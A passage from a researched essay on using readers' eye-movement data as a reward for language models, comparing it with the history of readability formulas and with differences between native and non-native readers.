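With so few readers, the averages are also noisy. One of the measures in the contest was the proportion of readers who fixated a word, and the best system missed it by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hollenstein and colleagues suggest that this measure is hard to predict because it depends more on the individual reader. Chance could account for much of the error too. If two-thirds of all readers would fixate a word, the proportion among 12 of them has this standard error:

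√(0.67 × 0.33 / 12) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

Even a predictor given the true proportion would often miss by ten percentage points or more. Each of the 12 readers in ZuCo 1.0 moves the figure by about eight points, so an unusual reader who was included would influence it considerably. This makes it more important who the 12 were.

### Uneven recordings

Equipment also affects whose reading counts, because it records some people better than others. The trackers behind ZuCo film the eye under infrared light. Reflections from glasses or a drooping eyelid can interfere with the recording, and a webcam has a poorer picture to begin with. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, needs good contact between the electrodes and the scalp, and thick or tightly curled hair makes that harder.

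Studies lose more participants to poor data online than in laboratories. The OASST-ETC team dropped two of 26 people over data quality, whereas nearly half of Chang and colleagues' webcam users missed at least one threshold for calibration or reading coverage. If such failures were random, they would only make the sample smaller. But if glasses caused many of them, for instance, a corpus would disproportionately lose older readers, who are more likely to need glasses to read.

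Cleaning the data can add to the effect. A tracker's estimate of gaze tends to drift up or down during a session, until fixations on one line appear to land on the line above or below. The *EMTeC* team moved such fixations back to the correct word by hand, and Säuberli and colleagues made similar corrections and removed recordings that were too poor to use. These corrections require inferring which line the person was reading, which is easy when the eyes move line by line and harder when they jump about. Readers with the most irregular eye movements are therefore probably the most likely to lose data or have it corrected wrongly.

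An EEG experiment with a robot shows how uneven signal quality can turn into uneven influence. No one in it was reading, but the reward worked much as a reading-based one might. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings of 12 people watching a robot to train a simulated robot arm. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response, and a decoder estimated the probability p that the watcher had just seen one. The arm's reward was

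total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α sets the weight of the human signal. With α at 0.3, the arm succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts, compared with 22 per cent without the brain signals, though results varied widely between runs. The decoder worked better for some people than for others. Even so, the arm learned faster with the signals of nearly every one of the 12, including some whom the decoder read only moderately well. Kim and colleagues had also trained each person's decoder on the other 11 people, which is the kind of test on new people that the gaze predictors lack.

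These results suggest that a reward can tolerate a good deal of variation in signal quality. However, the formula gives more weight to people whose signals are easier to decode. Suppose two people see the robot make the same mistake. The decoder reads the first person clearly and gives p = 0.9, which changes the reward by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.12. It reads the second person poorly and gives p = 0.55, which changes the reward by −0.015. The first person's reaction counts eight times as much, although both may have minded the mistake equally. Kim and colleagues trained each arm on one person's signals, so no participant's signals were weighed against another's. In a system that pooled all 12, the people whom the equipment reads well would have most of the influence on training. Shrinking uncertain signals towards zero is sensible engineering, but it would have this effect even if nobody intended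 it.

### What suits an experiment may not suit a reward

Researchers have good reasons for narrowing and cleaning their data. A fixation shorter than 100 ms is unlikely to reflect language processing. Very long reading times skew the data, which many statistical methods handle badly. Cop and colleagues matched their bilinguals and their comparison group on age and education so that they could attribute differences in reading to language rather than to age or schooling.

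The GECO paper criticised earlier corpora for treating readers as if they knew only the language they were reading in, at a time when more than half of Europeans knew at least two. GECO was an attempt to correct this.

Averaging also has a solid defence. Cop and colleagues split each group of readers in half and compared the halves' average times on the same words. For the monolinguals, reliability was 0.91 for total reading time and 0.65 for the duration of the first fixation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fourteen students are therefore enough to establish how long students like them spend on a word in total. But both halves were psychology students, so their agreement cannot show how long anyone else would spend.

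Recruiting only students is acceptable in a study of how word frequency affects reading, because the researcher can report it in the paper and others can repeat the study with different people. A reward model trained on those students' reading times receives no description of the students, and its scores then shape the answers that everybody gets.

Recording more people of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose the recorded group takes 250 ms on average over a certain word, with a standard deviation of 120 ms between readers, while a group that nobody recorded takes 400 ms. When a predictor applies the recorded average to the other group, the expected squared error is

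(400 − 250)² + 120² / n

where n is the number of people recorded. The typical error, which is the square root of this, is 154 ms with 12 readers and 150 ms with 1,200. For the recorded group the first term is zero, and the same expansion cuts the typical error from 35 ms to 3.5. Laboratories have good reason to want larger samples, but almost all of the benefit goes to people who resemble the sample. The remaining 150 ms can distort comparisons between responses only if the gap varies from word to word.

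Trimming long reading times can also remove information that is useful in a reward. An experimenter measuring the average effect of word frequency may want to discard a 700 ms stop, because the reader may have been daydreaming. But if the reader stopped because the word was hard, that stop may be the most useful observation on the page for a system meant to learn which words give people trouble. It is hard to tell from a single recording which explanation is right. Daydreaming is unlikely when several readers stop at the same word, so a team building a reward could keep the long times that recur across readers and drop the isolated ones. This rule would still discard the long times of a reader whose difficulties nobody else in the sample shares.

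A defender of gaze signals could reply that a narrow sample of readers need not produce a signal that fits only those readers. If the people left out would find the same responses easier, 54 readers could stand in for everyone. The make-up of the corpora can't rule this out, but existing recordings could test it. GECO contains monolinguals and bilinguals reading the same English novel, and in CELER half of the sentences are common to all readers, native and non-native. A team could train one predictor on each group, score the same pairs of chatbot responses with both, and count how often the predictors differ on which response is easier.

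## What readability formulas show about norms taken from one group

Readability formulas are an older clarity measure that researchers fitted to some readers and other people then applied to everyone. They score how hard a text is from a few counts, usually of word length and sentence length. American educators built the first ones in the 1920s to match schoolbooks to pupils, and DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, counts 200 of them by the 1980s.

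Critics of readability formulas have argued that the people whose answers set the coefficients differ from the people who read the texts. Critics have also argued that long words and long sentences accompany difficulty without causing much of it, and that writers who aim for a good score damage their texts. All three objections could also apply to gaze signals, but recording more kinds of reader would address only the first.

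### Scoring two passages

Rudolf Flesch, an Austrian lawyer who became a readability researcher at Columbia University, published the Flesch Reading Ease formula in 1948:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A score of 30 means "very difficult" and 70 means "easy". In 1975 a team working for the US Navy fitted new coefficients to the same two counts, so that the result would be an American school grade:

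Flesch–Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here a lower number means an easier text. Both formulas come with Microsoft Word. To see what they measure, take two invented versions of a warning:

*Smooth:* The boiler must cool before you open the valve, because the steam inside can burn your hands.

*Choppy:* Open the valve. The boiler must cool. That comes first. It can burn your hands. There is steam inside.

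| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 17 | 1 | 22 | 80.1 | 6.3 |
| Choppy | 19 | 5 | 22 | 105.0 | −0.4 |

The smooth version's grade is 0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × 22/17 − 15.59 = 6.3. The choppy version scores above the top of Flesch's scale, and its grade is below the first year of school. Yet its reader has to work out that "that" means the cooling and "it" means steam, which the text has not mentioned yet. Someone who follows the instructions in order will open the valve while the boiler is hot. Neither formula has a term for sentence order or for words such as "because", so shuffling the five sentences would leave both scores unchanged.

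### Whose answers set the coefficients

Flesch fitted his formula to the *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, short passages with questions that McCall and Crabbs published in 1926. He treated a passage as suited to a grade if children at that level answered about 75 per cent of its questions correctly. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, object that McCall and Crabbs intended the lessons only as practice exercises, not as a measure of reading ability across ages, classes or cultures.

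Flesch himself wrote in 1948 that children's test answers were "not the best criterion for general readability", and that data on how easily and with how much interest adults read would be far better, but that nobody had such data. Giles (2026), in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice*, finds it odd that he did not collect some, since the war had just filled American colleges with adult students. Despite its name, Flesch Reading Ease is therefore based on what children understood, without any data on how much effort reading took.

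*Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) used the test results of 531 adults, all enlisted Navy personnel at four technical schools in the autumn of 1974. Most had finished high school recently and had been in the Navy for less than six months. Each took a standard reading test and then tried to fill the gaps in nine of 18 training-manual passages from which every fifth word had been removed (a cloze test). A passage's grade was the reading level at which half of the sailors filled at least 35 per cent of the gaps correctly. The team then used regression to predict these 18 grades from word length and sentence length.

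The sailors were carefully sampled. Their average score on the Navy's general aptitude test was 54.7, against 54.3 for all enlisted personnel. But even for these readers, the new formula's predictions could be far off. "When to Salute" had a measured grade of 5.8 but a predicted grade of 9.3, presumably because new sailors already knew the rules for saluting. A passage on who owns the stock in military supply centres had a measured grade of 16.0 and a predicted grade of 12.7.

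Kincaid and colleagues describe their formulas as "specifically for Navy use", but other institutions adopted the Flesch–Kincaid formula. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, recommended in 2001 that material for patients be at eighth-grade level, and Giles notes that the formula gives this kind of figure. A hospital that checks a leaflet with the formula is using a standard based on how young sailors read about ropes and valves.

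This might not matter if every group's coefficients ranked texts in the same order. The two Flesch formulas do not. Suppose one text has shorter sentences and another has shorter words:

| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Reading Ease | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentences | 12 | 1.7 | 50.8 | 9.2 |
| Shorter words | 22 | 1.5 | 57.6 | 10.7 |

Flesch's formula can rate a text with shorter words but longer sentences as easier than another text, while the Navy's rates it as harder. One extra syllable per word adds as much difficulty as about 83 extra words per sentence in Flesch's formula, and about 30 in the Navy's. Both formulas use the same counts, but someone who applied only one would not notice that the other ranks the texts differently.

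The Navy's own results count against the simple explanation that sailors mind long sentences more than schoolchildren do. When the same team refitted the Automated Readability Index, which counts letters instead of syllables, sentence length lost weight relative to word length. An extra letter per word had counted as much as about nine extra words per sentence, and after refitting it counted as much as 16. If the sailors were simply more sensitive to sentence length than the readers behind the older formulas, sentence length should have gained weight in both. The passages and the type of test had changed along with the readers, and 18 passages are not many from which to estimate three numbers. The coefficients therefore reflect the whole study that produced them, including who took part.

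Dialect gives a clearer case of readers differing over the same text. Bruce and colleagues quote a reading course written partly in Black Vernacular English, in which a man called Willie finds "a lightweight gig" that pays only "chump change". Readers who know the dialect find the passage fairly simple, while others have to infer what the words mean. The syllable and sentence counts are the same for both groups, so a formula based on them gives both the same score. New coefficients could make that score right for either group, but not for both.

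A formula can also become less accurate as a group's reading changes. George Spache published a formula for children's books in 1953 and revised it in 1978 because he thought a formula had to change to stay accurate for current books.

### Long words and sentences as symptoms

Even if a formula is based on the right readers, shortening a text's words and sentences will help them only if length was part of what made the text hard. Formula-makers chose to measure word and sentence length largely for practical reasons. DuBay describes how Gray and Leary, who tested about a thousand adults for a book published in 1935, judged content slightly more important than style, and both more important than format and organisation. They built their formula from style because they could count it.

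Duffy and U'Ren (1982) tested the causal assumption directly in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*. They took eight passages from a published reading test and wrote three simpler versions of each. In the first they replaced hard words with words from lists of common vocabulary, in the second they broke the text into simple sentences of at most two phrases, and in the third they did both.

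| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

The readers were male Navy recruits, very similar to the people whose scores were used to derive the Flesch–Kincaid formula, so a difference in population is unlikely to explain the results. In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before reading each passage. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0 to 63.3 per cent, and simpler sentences made no significant difference. Weaker readers did slightly worse on the version simplified in both ways than on the original, even though the simplified version was rated six grade levels lower.

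Duffy and U'Ren then tested whether simplification might work better under other conditions. Under time pressure, with 571 recruits, simpler words raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0 to 30.7 per cent. In a cloze test with 124 recruits, scores on the original and on the version with both changes differed by 1.5 points. The only sizeable gain came when 244 recruits read without knowing the questions and answered from memory. Simpler words then improved the weaker readers' performance by 13 per cent. But simplifying the words had lowered the grade least, and adding simpler sentences reduced the benefit. The gains from simpler words may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the questions too.

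Passages with higher readability grades were harder, but lowering a passage's grade did little for comprehension. Within each version, the researchers compared the grades of the eight passages with the number of questions that recruits answered correctly. The correlation was −0.70 in one experiment and −0.57 in another for the original passages, and −0.77 and −0.84 for the passages with both changes. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses simple words but also organises the material well and gives examples, so short words may only mark texts that are clear for other reasons. The correlations are uncertain because they rest on eight passages. The researchers also accept that simplification can help in extreme cases, where readers do not know much of the vocabulary, the sentences are extremely complex and the task goes beyond looking something up.

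*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) argues that long words cause less difficulty than they appear to. In a collection of five million words of school English, "unladylike" occurred only twice and "caveman" once. "Unladylike" also has four syllables, but a child who knows the parts of either word can work out the whole. Anderson and Davison expect such words to trouble mainly children who have difficulty splitting words into parts, perhaps the weakest quarter of readers in the middle grades. If they are right, word length causes difficulty for some readers but mostly just accompanies it for the rest, and a formula with a single coefficient for word length averages over the two groups.

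Short words can also express hard ideas. Giles recounts a 1981 example from Janice Redish, a specialist in document design, in which two formulas placed Plato's *Parmenides*, a notoriously difficult dialogue about unity and being, between the fourth and eighth grades.

### Writing to the formula

A measure that works tolerably on existing texts can stop working once writers try to score well on it. Kincaid and colleagues recognised this danger in 1975, noting that anyone revising a text can simply cut its sentences in two. Bruce and colleagues give an example from a school reader about forest fires. In the original, a tree heals its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". An adapter ended the sentence at "wounds" and began another with "It will grow new bark". This change lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 8.3 to 3.3, but the reader now has to infer that growing bark is how the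 tree heals, which the word "by" had made explicit.

Replacing words from a list also introduces errors. One passage in the Navy experiments describes Spanish soldiers slipping out of a city at night and reaching an open causeway, with safety on the opposite shore. The version with simpler words replaced two terms with common but inaccurate ones. The causeway became a "highway", which leaves the shore unexplained, and the "van" of the army, meaning its leading troops, became a "look-out".

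Davison and Kantor (1982) studied how adapters changed school texts and found that the results were best when the adapter worked as a conscientious writer instead of aiming for a set readability level. Good adapters also made changes that no formula rewards, such as putting ideas in a logical order and allowing for what readers already knew. Publishers still had a reason to write to the formulas, because some American states would consider a series of school readers only if it met formula criteria. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) argued that books written to meet such criteria were sometimes harder to understand.

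In automatic text simplification, a program rewrites a text for readers who would struggle with the original. Researchers often judge the result with Flesch–Kincaid because it is quick and familiar. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) showed that trivial edits to a system's output could greatly improve its Flesch–Kincaid grade while barely changing the other automatic scores. Researchers have paid more attention to how those other scores relate to human judgement than to how readability formulas do, and *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) aims to fill that gap.

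A formula can also be part of the reward. In 2021, Laban and colleagues trained a simplification system with a reward that combined the Flesch–Kincaid grade and word frequency with checks that the text stayed fluent and kept its content. People given its output finished a comprehension task about 18 per cent faster. So a crude measure can be useful in training if other parts of the reward block shortcuts to a good score. If the grade were the only reward, the choppy boiler warning would always score higher than the smooth one. A human editor might notice the danger to the reader's hands, but reinforcement learning has no such check unless someone builds it into the reward.

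### What defenders of the formulas reply

Many defenders of the formulas agree with much of this. George Klare, who reviewed the field for decades, and his colleagues wrote in 1969 that scores "are better thought of as rough guides than as highly accurate values". DuBay traces warnings against mechanical use to 1934. Klare also advised writers to use familiar, concrete words and direct sentences, and to apply the formula only afterwards, as a check. He thought rewriting might make no difference if readers are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time. Duffy and U'Ren chose unfamiliar topics and readers with little motivation to give simplification its best chance under Klare's account, so the small effects they found are harder for defenders to dismiss.

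Defenders of the formulas also argue that they are practical. DuBay accepts that testing documents on users is useful and even necessary, but points out that it does not give an objective prediction of difficulty. Testing every document is also impossible. A 1976 estimate quoted by Duffy and U'Ren put the Navy's technical manuals at 25 million pages, with 400,000 added or revised each year. Judges also disagreed about which texts were clear. Even a rough screen can find a real problem. In 2003, Wegner and Girasek used a formula to check 107 sets of instructions for installing child car seats. The average was at tenth-grade level, which they considered too hard for about 80 per cent of American adults, and other studies had found that people used most car seats incorrectly. The formula could not show that the wording caused the mistakes, but it gave manufacturers a reason to investigate whether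 it did.

Researchers disagree about how well readability formulas predict difficulty. Bruce and colleagues cite a 1976 review by Klare in which 39 of 65 studies found the expected relationship between formula scores and measures such as comprehension or reading speed. Only half of the studies that measured comprehension found it. In a 1957 study, 171 naval cadets rated nine sets of test instructions for how understandable they were, and the rank correlation with Flesch's scores was −0.65, the opposite of what the formula implies. Defenders of the formulas cite much stronger results, in which formulas account for 60 to 80 per cent or more of the variation in how hard texts are.

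Anderson and Davison explain how such high figures can mislead. Researchers had usually averaged the scores of all the pupils in a grade before fitting the formula, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose a formula explains a tenth of the variation in single readers' scores, and the other nine-tenths vary independently from reader to reader. For averages over n readers, the share it explains is

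1 / (1 + 9/n)

The same formula may explain 10 per cent of the variation for one reader and 80 per cent for the average of 36. The lower figure applies to a teacher choosing a book for one child, but it is only Anderson and Davison's guess, since nobody had done the analysis on individuals. There is firmer evidence that the range of texts also matters. Bormuth's text measures explained 80 to 85 per cent of the variation across texts of widely differing difficulty, but only 20 to 40 per cent when other researchers repeated the study with seventh-graders and texts meant for them.

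It is fair to say that readability formulas predict average difficulty, provided that the user wants an average and the readers resemble those in the sample. Averaging also hides whether particular readers tend to find particular texts hard. A formula could predict the grade averages well and still be badly wrong for a minority who find different things difficult.

### Formulas refitted for non-native readers

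Fitting a readability formula to answers from its intended readers may improve it only slightly. In 1999 Gerald Greenfield gave about 200 Japanese university students cloze tests on academic passages that Bormuth had earlier used with American pupils. He fitted a new formula to their scores using letters per word and words per sentence, and it was only slightly more accurate than the classic formulas with their original coefficients. The classic formulas therefore worked fairly well, at least for these readers and passages.

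Crossley, Greenfield and McNamara improved on this in 2008 by changing the inputs. They analysed the same students' scores with Coh-Metrix, software that measures how the parts of a text hang together, and published the Coh-Metrix L2 Reading Index:

index = −45.0 + 52.2 × (content-word overlap) + 61.3 × (syntactic similarity) + 22.2 × (log word frequency)

A higher value means an easier text. Content-word overlap measures how far neighbouring sentences share words such as nouns and verbs, and syntactic similarity measures how alike their structures are. The index predicted the students' scores better than the traditional formulas. It has no term for sentence length, so splitting a sentence in two no longer automatically lowers the measured difficulty. In the choppy boiler warning, neighbouring sentences share no content words, so its overlap is zero.

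The index does more to address the criticism that formulas measure only surface features than the criticism that they are fitted to one population. Greenfield had already fitted a formula to different readers with little gain, and most of the later improvement came from measuring different features of the text. To find out whether Japanese students and native readers need different formulas, researchers would have to fit the same inputs to both groups' scores on the same passages and compare the coefficients. The students were also a single group with one first language, and a formula fitted to them may suit Spanish-speaking factory workers no better than Flesch's does. Writers could also game the index by repeating the same nouns in sentences with the same structure.

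### How far the parallel with gaze signals goes

Gaze predictors most resemble readability formulas in how they come to represent a group. Researchers fit a model to some readers' averaged behaviour, and people who never see the sample then use the model. The Navy formula had the better sample, with 531 people matched to the population it was meant for, whereas neither of GazeReward's predictors was trained on data from more than 114. The formula was still used outside the Navy despite this careful sampling, so describing the readers in a corpus paper is unlikely to limit where a predictor is used.

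The inputs overlap as well. Word length and word frequency, which are closely related to the counts in the formulas, could account for most of what Säuberli and colleagues' predictor explained. Training a language model to lower predicted reading time could therefore amount to training it to write to a more precise readability formula. The evidence from the Navy recruits suggests checking whether people understand the new text better, as well as whether its score has improved.

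Readability formulas come mostly from comprehension tests, while gaze reflects reading ease. Flesch wanted data on ease but could not get it, and eye tracking supplies it. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that the formulas predict adults' reading ease poorly, so gaze adds information the formulas lack. But however weakly their scores are linked to comprehension, formulas drawn from these tests were at least based on readers' answers to questions about passages. A gaze score has no such basis, so a text can score well when readers move through it smoothly but misunderstand it.

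Gaze also shows which words give a reader trouble. Someone reading the choppy boiler warning would probably slow down at "that" or look back at the earlier sentences. A system built on recorded gaze could learn from this, even from a single reader whom no corpus represents. It would need total reading time to detect the rereading, and a gaze predictor would reproduce the rereading only if its training texts had caused similar trouble.

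The formulas are easier to check in one respect. Their coefficients are published, so anyone can find, by hand, two texts that Flesch's formula and the Navy's formula rank in opposite orders. A gaze predictor with 125 million parameters is too large to check this way. Someone has to record another group's eye movements to find the texts on which the predictor would fail that group.

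## Native and non-native readers

Berzak and Levy (2023), in *Eye Movement Traces of Linguistic Knowledge in Native and Non-Native Reading*, cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of English speakers are not native speakers. Gaze predictors are trained mostly on data from native readers, so many people who use a chatbot in English will get answers tuned to how native speakers read. This matters little if non-native readers are only slower, but they may also differ from native readers in which answers they find hard.

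### The same people reading in two languages

Cop, Drieghe and Duyck (2015), in *Eye Movement Patterns in Natural Reading*, compared how GECO's 19 Dutch–English bilinguals read in each language. Each had read half of the novel in Dutch and half in English. The comparison used 210 pairs of sentences that were translations of each other, with the same number of words and almost the same average word length.

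| Measure | Reading in Dutch (L1) | Reading in English (L2) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence (ms) | 1,254 | 1,523 | +21 |
| Fixations per sentence | 5.6 | 6.8 | +21 |
| Average fixation (ms) | 213 | 239 | +12 |
| Length of forward saccades (letters) | 9.5 | 8.3 | −12 |
| Words skipped on the first pass (%) | 52.3 | 47.6 | −9 |
| Chance of a regression (%) | 22.6 | 24.1 | Not significant |

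The bilinguals understood both halves about equally well, answering 79 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 81 per cent in Dutch. They were no slower in Dutch than 14 English monolinguals reading the original, so their slower reading in English came from the language rather than from bilingualism in general.

Some of what looks like non-native reading, however, is the individual's own way of reading. The project behind *Text reading in English as a second language* recorded students with 11 other first languages, plus a native comparison group, reading the same English texts. It also recorded the non-native students reading in their own languages, and found that they read much the same way in both. Their fluency and comprehension in English had different predictors, which is a reason not to treat non-native reading times as a measure of comprehension. A second round of recordings,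 published in 2025 in *New data on text reading in English as a second language*, added 660 readers from 13 language backgrounds.

Cop and colleagues found that average fixations grew longer in sentences with more words, and in sentences with longer words, only when people were reading English. Because this is an average per fixation, it doesn't increase merely because a longer sentence has more words to be slow on. The difference is therefore in how sensitive readers were to sentence length and word length. A uniform slowdown in a second language, such as every word taking a fifth longer, would widen the gaps between texts without changing their order.

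People made more regressions in sentences with longer words when they read in Dutch, their native language, but fewer when they read in English. A system that treated regressions as a sign of difficulty could therefore rank two sentences in opposite orders depending on whether it used native or non-native reading. The result only just reached statistical significance, though, and may have little to do with difficulty. Cop and colleagues suggest that readers skip short words more often and then have to go back to them, while in a second language they spend so long on a long word the first time that they have less need to return to it.

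### Rare words and unexpected words

Berzak and Levy had a much larger and more varied sample, the 69 native and 296 non-native readers of *CELER*. The non-native readers spoke Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish, and each took a standard English test. Berzak and Levy estimated how much of each person's reading time on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* was due to a word's rarity and how much to its surprisal. They measured rarity as the negative log of the word's frequency in English, which has the same unit as surprisal but does not depend on the preceding words.

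Rare words slowed non-native readers more than native readers on all three measures (first fixation, first-pass reading time and total reading time). High surprisal also slowed them more on the last two, but by a smaller margin. When Berzak and Levy adjusted for each reader's overall speed, only the extra effect of rarity remained, so the extra effect of surprisal was roughly what one would expect from slower readers.

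Surprisal affected total reading time more than word rarity did for native readers, while the reverse was true for non-native readers. Berzak and Levy call this a lexicon–context tradeoff. They suggest that learners have less experience from which to predict the next word, so they rely more on how well they know the word.

This is the kind of difference that can change the order of two texts. Suppose one answer about plants keeps repeating "photosynthesis", a rare word that becomes predictable after its first appearance. Another answer rephrases the idea each time in common words that are harder to predict. Leaving out the baselines, which cancel, two invented readers would fare as follows:

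| | Native reader | Non-native reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per bit of rarity (ms) | 2 | 8 |
| Cost per bit of surprisal (ms) | 4 | 5 |
| Repeating answer (rarity 12, surprisal 4) | 40 | 116 |
| Rephrasing answer (rarity 11, surprisal 5) | 42 | 113 |
| Easier answer | Repeating | Rephrasing |

The invented native reader prefers the answer that reuses the technical term, and the non-native reader prefers the one that avoids it. This example doesn't show how often real answers differ in this way. Common words also tend to be predictable, so in most pairs commonness and predictability will favour the same answer.

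The tradeoff itself is uncertain. Berzak and Levy computed surprisal with GPT-2, a language model trained on text written largely by fluent writers. GPT-2's surprisal may be a poor guide to what a learner expects next, in which case the results would understate how much learners' own expectations affect their reading. Berzak and Levy's simulations of readers who had simply seen less English did not reproduce the pattern, but they did not settle the question. Participants also read sentences one at a time, so they had less context to predict from than readers of a whole article would.

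The effect of word rarity was also nonlinear. The rarest words slowed non-native readers more than the trend for more common words would suggest, possibly because some readers did not know them. A predictor trained on native readers will have few examples of an educated adult stopping at a word they have never seen.

### Agreement about simplified news

The best evidence for a signal that native and non-native readers could share comes from Gruteke Klein and colleagues. They combined the 360 native readers in OneStop with 278 non-native readers, who had ten first languages between them and had started learning English at an average age of 9.6. Everyone read from the same 30 *Guardian* articles, which contain 162 paragraphs. Language teachers simplified the articles by judgement rather than by formula, cutting the average sentence from 20.8 words to 16.9 and the average word from 4.91 letters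 to 4.72. Each person read 27 original and 27 simplified paragraphs, and the computer chose at random which version they saw.

Simplified paragraphs saved native readers an average of 12 ms per word and non-native readers 32 ms, but individuals varied. Of the native readers, 42 per cent read the simplified paragraphs significantly faster, compared with 69 per cent of the non-native readers. With 27 paragraphs of each kind, a saving of 12 ms is hard to distinguish from one person's ordinary variation, while a saving of 32 ms is easier to detect. The other 58 per cent of native readers therefore didn't necessarily do better with the originals.

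Gruteke Klein and colleagues used these savings to test 20 ways of scoring readability. For each paragraph they calculated

saving = reading time on the original − reading time on the simplified version

and the corresponding drop in each method's score. A good method should show its largest drops on the paragraphs where readers saved the most time, so the researchers judged each method by the correlation between the two. Comparing versions of the same paragraph matters because it keeps the topic constant. Without that control, most of the methods looked better than they were, since some topics are both harder to read about and full of long words.

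The 20 methods included six traditional formulas, such as Flesch–Kincaid, and two commercial systems that American schools use to grade texts. Another six were large language models from 2024 and 2025, which the researchers asked to name a suitable school grade. Nearly all the methods did poorly, and newer ones were no better than old ones. The Coh-Metrix L2 Reading Index, whose coefficients come from Japanese students' answers, was one of the trained methods, which mostly had low correlations, so basing a score on non-native readers' comprehension did not ensure that it tracked reading ease.

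Simple properties of words usually did better than traditional readability formulas. Surprisal was the best predictor overall, and word length, word frequency and entropy (how uncertain a language model is about the next word) also did well. The strongest traditional formulas, Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau, correlate closely with word length. The results were largely similar when the researchers analysed native and non-native readers separately, and when readers were looking for one piece of information instead of reading for general understanding.

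A developer could reasonably take this as support for using one signal for both groups. If native and non-native readers both save time on paragraphs with lower surprisal and shorter words, then training a model to write such paragraphs should help both. Non-native readers would save more time, and they need the help more.

However, two groups can share a predictor and still disagree about particular texts. Suppose surprisal has a correlation of r with each group's savings. The correlation between the groups' savings must then lie somewhere in the range

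2r² − 1 to 1

If r were 0.5, an invented value, surprisal would explain a quarter of the variation in each group's savings, and the groups would agree on that quarter. The remaining three-quarters might match perfectly, making the correlation between the groups' savings 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, or be exactly opposed, making it 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Exact opposition is implausible, but the groups could have a similar set of predictors and still disagree a good deal.

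What a reward needs is agreement on individual pairs of answers. If the differences in reading time follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the two groups' differences have a correlation of ρ, the share of pairs on which they agree about the easier answer is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With a correlation of 0.8, native and non-native readers would agree on about 80 per cent of pairs of answers, and with a correlation of 0.5, on 67 per cent. Even at 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, the native signal would favour the answer that non-native readers find harder in one pair in five. In many of those pairs the two answers would be almost equally hard, so the wrong choice would matter little.

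The OneStop recordings could supply the correlation. Gruteke Klein and colleagues already calculate it as part of the significance test they use to compare the groups. It would need careful interpretation, because each version of a paragraph had an average of only about 60 native and 46 non-native readers, and chance differences between readers make any two groups look less alike than they are. A fair benchmark would be how closely two halves of the native group agree.

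This does not fully contradict Berzak and Levy's finding that rarity matters more than surprisal to non-native readers, because the teachers' versions improved both. However, a language model trained to lower a score may well produce texts that improve one and worsen the other.

### Native readers' gaze, non-native readers' texts

Säuberli and colleagues tried the arrangement that worries critics. They took stories steered by their gaze predictor, which had learned only from native readers, and gave them to 12 native and 12 non-native readers. The system had ranked possible continuations by

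total score = log probability of the text so far + w × predicted first-pass reading time

Setting w to −2 should make the text easier to read, and setting it to +2 should make it harder. Readers saw stories from both settings and from the unsteered model, where w is 0. In the −2 version of a story about a woman who always finishes second, she "had come in second place" for as long as she could remember. In the +2 version, she is "the perpetual runner-up".

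The steering worked for both groups. The predicted times correlated with the native readers' actual first-pass times at 0.552 and with the non-native readers' at 0.585. On the text held back during training, the figure was 0.596. The predictor fit non-native readers slightly better even though it was built on native readers. This is possible because a correlation ignores both a reader's baseline and the overall size of their responses. If non-native readers slow down at the same words as native readers, only more, the pattern will stand out better from the random variation in their times.

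The reading times give more detail:

| First-pass reading time per word | Native readers (ms) | Non-native readers (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered stories | 90.1 | 129.9 | 1.44 |
| Change on the harder stories | +30.3 | +47.7 | 1.57 |
| Change on the easier stories | −11.4 | −13.4 | 1.18 |
| Cost of one more letter | 21.0 | 27.4 | 1.30 |
| Saving per unit of prevalence | 12.7 | 22.3 | 1.76 |

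The times are shorter than a single fixation, presumably because skipped words count as zero. Prevalence measures how many native speakers know a word. A score of 0 means that half of them know it, and a score of 2 means that about 98 per cent do.

The ratios are not quite equal. If they all were, non-native readers would be proportionally slower and would rank every text as native readers do. By these coefficients, native readers would spend about 3 ms longer on a seven-letter word with a prevalence of 2 than on a six-letter word with a prevalence of 0.6, which about 73 per cent of native speakers know. Non-native readers would spend about 4 ms longer on the six-letter word. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this small reversal. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of prevalence runs from 5.4 to 20.0 ms for native readers and from 13.4 to 31.2 ms for non-native readers.

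Once Säuberli and colleagues took word length and prevalence into account, the steering had no remaining effect on native readers. For non-native readers, the easier stories also had no remaining effect, but the harder ones still added 8.1 ms per word, about a sixth of their full effect. The researchers think the most likely reason is that prevalence is based on how many native speakers know a word. A word that almost every native speaker knows may be new to a learner, who then takes far longer to read it than its prevalence suggests. Non-native readers also rated the harder stories as much more difficult and less natural.

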